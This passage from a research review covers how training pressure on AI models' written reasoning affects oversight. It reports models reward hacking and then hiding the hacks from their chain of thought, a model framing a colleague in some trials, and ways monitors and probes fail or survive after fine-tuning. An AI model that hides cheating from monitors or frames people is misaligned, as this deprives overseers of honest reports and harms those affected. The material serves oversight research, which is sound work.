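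The reason the other half remained is less clear. One possibility is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the code, so training that changes one also changes the other. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports this effect in toy environments, where penalizing a model for admitting in its output that it had cheated in a certain way also removed the admission from its reasoning.

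UK AISI also tried keeping the full penalty and subtracting half a point whenever the judge found the reasoning unfaithful. The reasoning became almost completely faithful, even though the model still earned 4 points for cheating successfully. However, the same judge supplied the training signal and measured the outcome, so a model might learn to satisfy that judge without becoming more honest in general. The researchers say they are unsure about such side effects.

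Models that cheated openly showed about three times as much misalignment on unrelated tests as models that cheated silently. This was true of both the model trained without the KL penalty and the one trained with the penalty and a reward for faithful reasoning. The penalty therefore didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour once the reasoning was open.

The researchers suspect that a model that cheats silently has memorized a trick, while one that cheats openly has practised reasoning its way to breaking a rule, and that this practice carries over to other situations. If so, anchoring leaves an overseer with a model that behaves somewhat better elsewhere but is harder to catch cheating. Misalignment rates were modest in either case. In March, the Olmo 32B model trained without a penalty had an average misalignment score of 6.4 percent, mostly because it framed a colleague in 27 percent of the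 trials that gave it the chance.

UK AISI calls these results preliminary. The three loopholes were easy, and the same ones worked on every problem. Frontier models may start out with more faithful reasoning, and their developers may filter such loopholes out of the training tasks. Outsiders don't know whether closed laboratories use a KL penalty, and many recent open recipes leave it out. UK AISI asks companies that say they don't train on written reasoning to also disclose indirect pressures on it, such as KL penalties and some forms of distillation. That seems reasonable, since a developer could apply this pressure without intending to influence the reasoning.

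### Google's accidental penalty

A developer can also put pressure on the reasoning by mistake. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

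If those features track the number of hacks, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled. By comparison, in a similar Google run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

Google's penalty targeted signs of hacking, so the model had a direct incentive to stop writing about it. UK AISI's KL penalty discouraged anything the reference model would be unlikely to write, whether or not it concerned hacking. Both penalties led models to leave hacks out of their reasoning, although most of the hacks in Google's run still appeared there at the end.

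OpenAI warned developers about the direct kind of pressure in 2025. *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes its finding that penalizing a model's reasoning about misbehaviour can teach the model to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. Anthropic has also trained against its models' reasoning by accident, judging by Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

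### Inspecting only the difference

*Model diffing* is the search for differences between two models' internal features or circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that it is hard to tell which features come from fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model may show an unfamiliar feature only because it is processing unfamiliar text.

One remedy uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. Researchers train it on the baseline's activations and then adapt it in three stages: first on the baseline's activations for the fine-tuning data, then on the fine-tuned model's activations for the old data, and then on the fine-tuned model's activations for the fine-tuning data. Features that appear only in the final stage probably come from the fine-tuning.

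A much simpler method can work when the training was narrow. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a baseline and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They subtracted the baseline's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens and averaged the results. Then they translated the average difference into words, and also added it back to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever it represented. For one model, which had learned to love cats by training only on sequences of numbers, the difference on this unrelated text translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

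A test of this used 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model's training had been about.

| What the agent could use | Broad purpose identified | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 test prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

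The exact baseline made little difference on the ten models the researchers checked. The agent did about as well when they subtracted the activations of an earlier version of each model, from before it had learned to chat.

These traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every training example shared a theme, so the model could lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. The traces faded when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data. One web document for every ten training documents weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could do little better than a rough guess. Most of the models still learned the false facts in the training documents, although one small Llama model learned them less well. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

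That result should worry people who expect anchoring to make differences easier to inspect. Mixing ordinary text into the training data discourages a model from changing its behaviour on such text, and so does a KL penalty that covers it. The penalty might therefore remove the trace that reveals the training while leaving the trained belief in place. Minder and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty, so this is only a guess.

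A developer can also decide in advance where the change will go, so that an overseer can have it deleted without anyone needing to understand it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) present one such method, GRAFT, in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a monitor flags a reward hack during training, GRAFT confines what the model learns from it to a designated adapter, which the developer removes afterwards. In their experiments, removing the adapter could prevent even hacks that the monitor couldn't detect, and the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

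### Reusing tools built for the baseline

If monitors built for the baseline still worked after fine-tuning, overseers wouldn't need to rebuild them for every new version. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using autoencoders that describe a model's activations in English. They took the autoencoders Anthropic had released for four open models and applied them, without retraining, to 20 fine-tuned versions of each model, all trained to play a guessing game in which the model conceals a secret word.

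They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations. A shift of 1 is about as large as the usual difference between unrelated prompts.

| Baseline | Shift, game prompts | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in variance explained, game prompts | Change in variance explained, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.09 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
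| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

The autoencoders mostly kept working, except on Llama, where the activations had also drifted furthest. The amount of drift doesn't fully explain the drop in performance, since Gemma 27B's activations drifted a good deal on the game prompts with little effect, and Llama's autoencoder lost more performance per unit of drift than the others did. Drift was three to five times as large on game prompts as on neutral ones, so an overseer who checks a tool only on neutral prompts will overrate it.

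Heavier retraining changed Qwen2.5-Coder so much that the original autoencoder no longer worked on it. That model had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly of code. The autoencoder showed no significant loss on three emergently misaligned versions of Qwen, so a tool can keep working on a model whose behaviour has changed badly. Good reconstruction also doesn't make the descriptions true, as the experiments with false warm starts showed.

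The autoencoders could also describe the difference between two models. When given a fine-tuned model's activations minus those of its baseline, they produced the secret word for most of the guessing-game models. This worked best on tokens before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything. The autoencoders did worse on the misaligned Qwen models. An automated judge graded each method from 1 to 5 on how well it helped an agent describe the training. The average score was 2.7 for the autoencoders, 3.6 for the simpler method from Minder and colleagues, and 1.8 for an agent that could only question the models.

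For a linear probe with fixed weights $w$, a short calculation shows what fine-tuning can do. If fine-tuning moves the activations by $\delta$, the score changes by

$$\delta^\top w \;\le\; \lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert$$

and it can fall by at most the same amount. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and no prompt's activations move by more than 0.5. Then every prompt that scored more than 0.5 above or below the probe's threshold keeps its verdict. If $\delta$ is the same for every prompt, as it roughly is in the traces that Minder and colleagues found, the ranking of prompts doesn't change at all, and the developer only has to adjust the threshold. Minder and colleagues also cite earlier findings that some directions linked to behaviour stay the same when a base model becomes a chat model, which is another reason to expect some probes to survive.

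This guarantee requires a limit on how far activations move. A KL penalty on outputs doesn't provide one, because a network's activations can change while it still produces the same text. The feature-space penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tried is closer to what a probe requires, but it seemed to constrain very little at the strengths they used.

Neither Minder and colleagues nor Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with a drift penalty to models fine-tuned without one. Their results make it plausible that some tools keep working when activations drift less, but they don't show that anchoring achieves this. A fair test would be to train pairs of models to the same level of skill, with and without a penalty, and apply the baseline's probes and autoencoders to both, using prompts from the subject of the fine-tuning.
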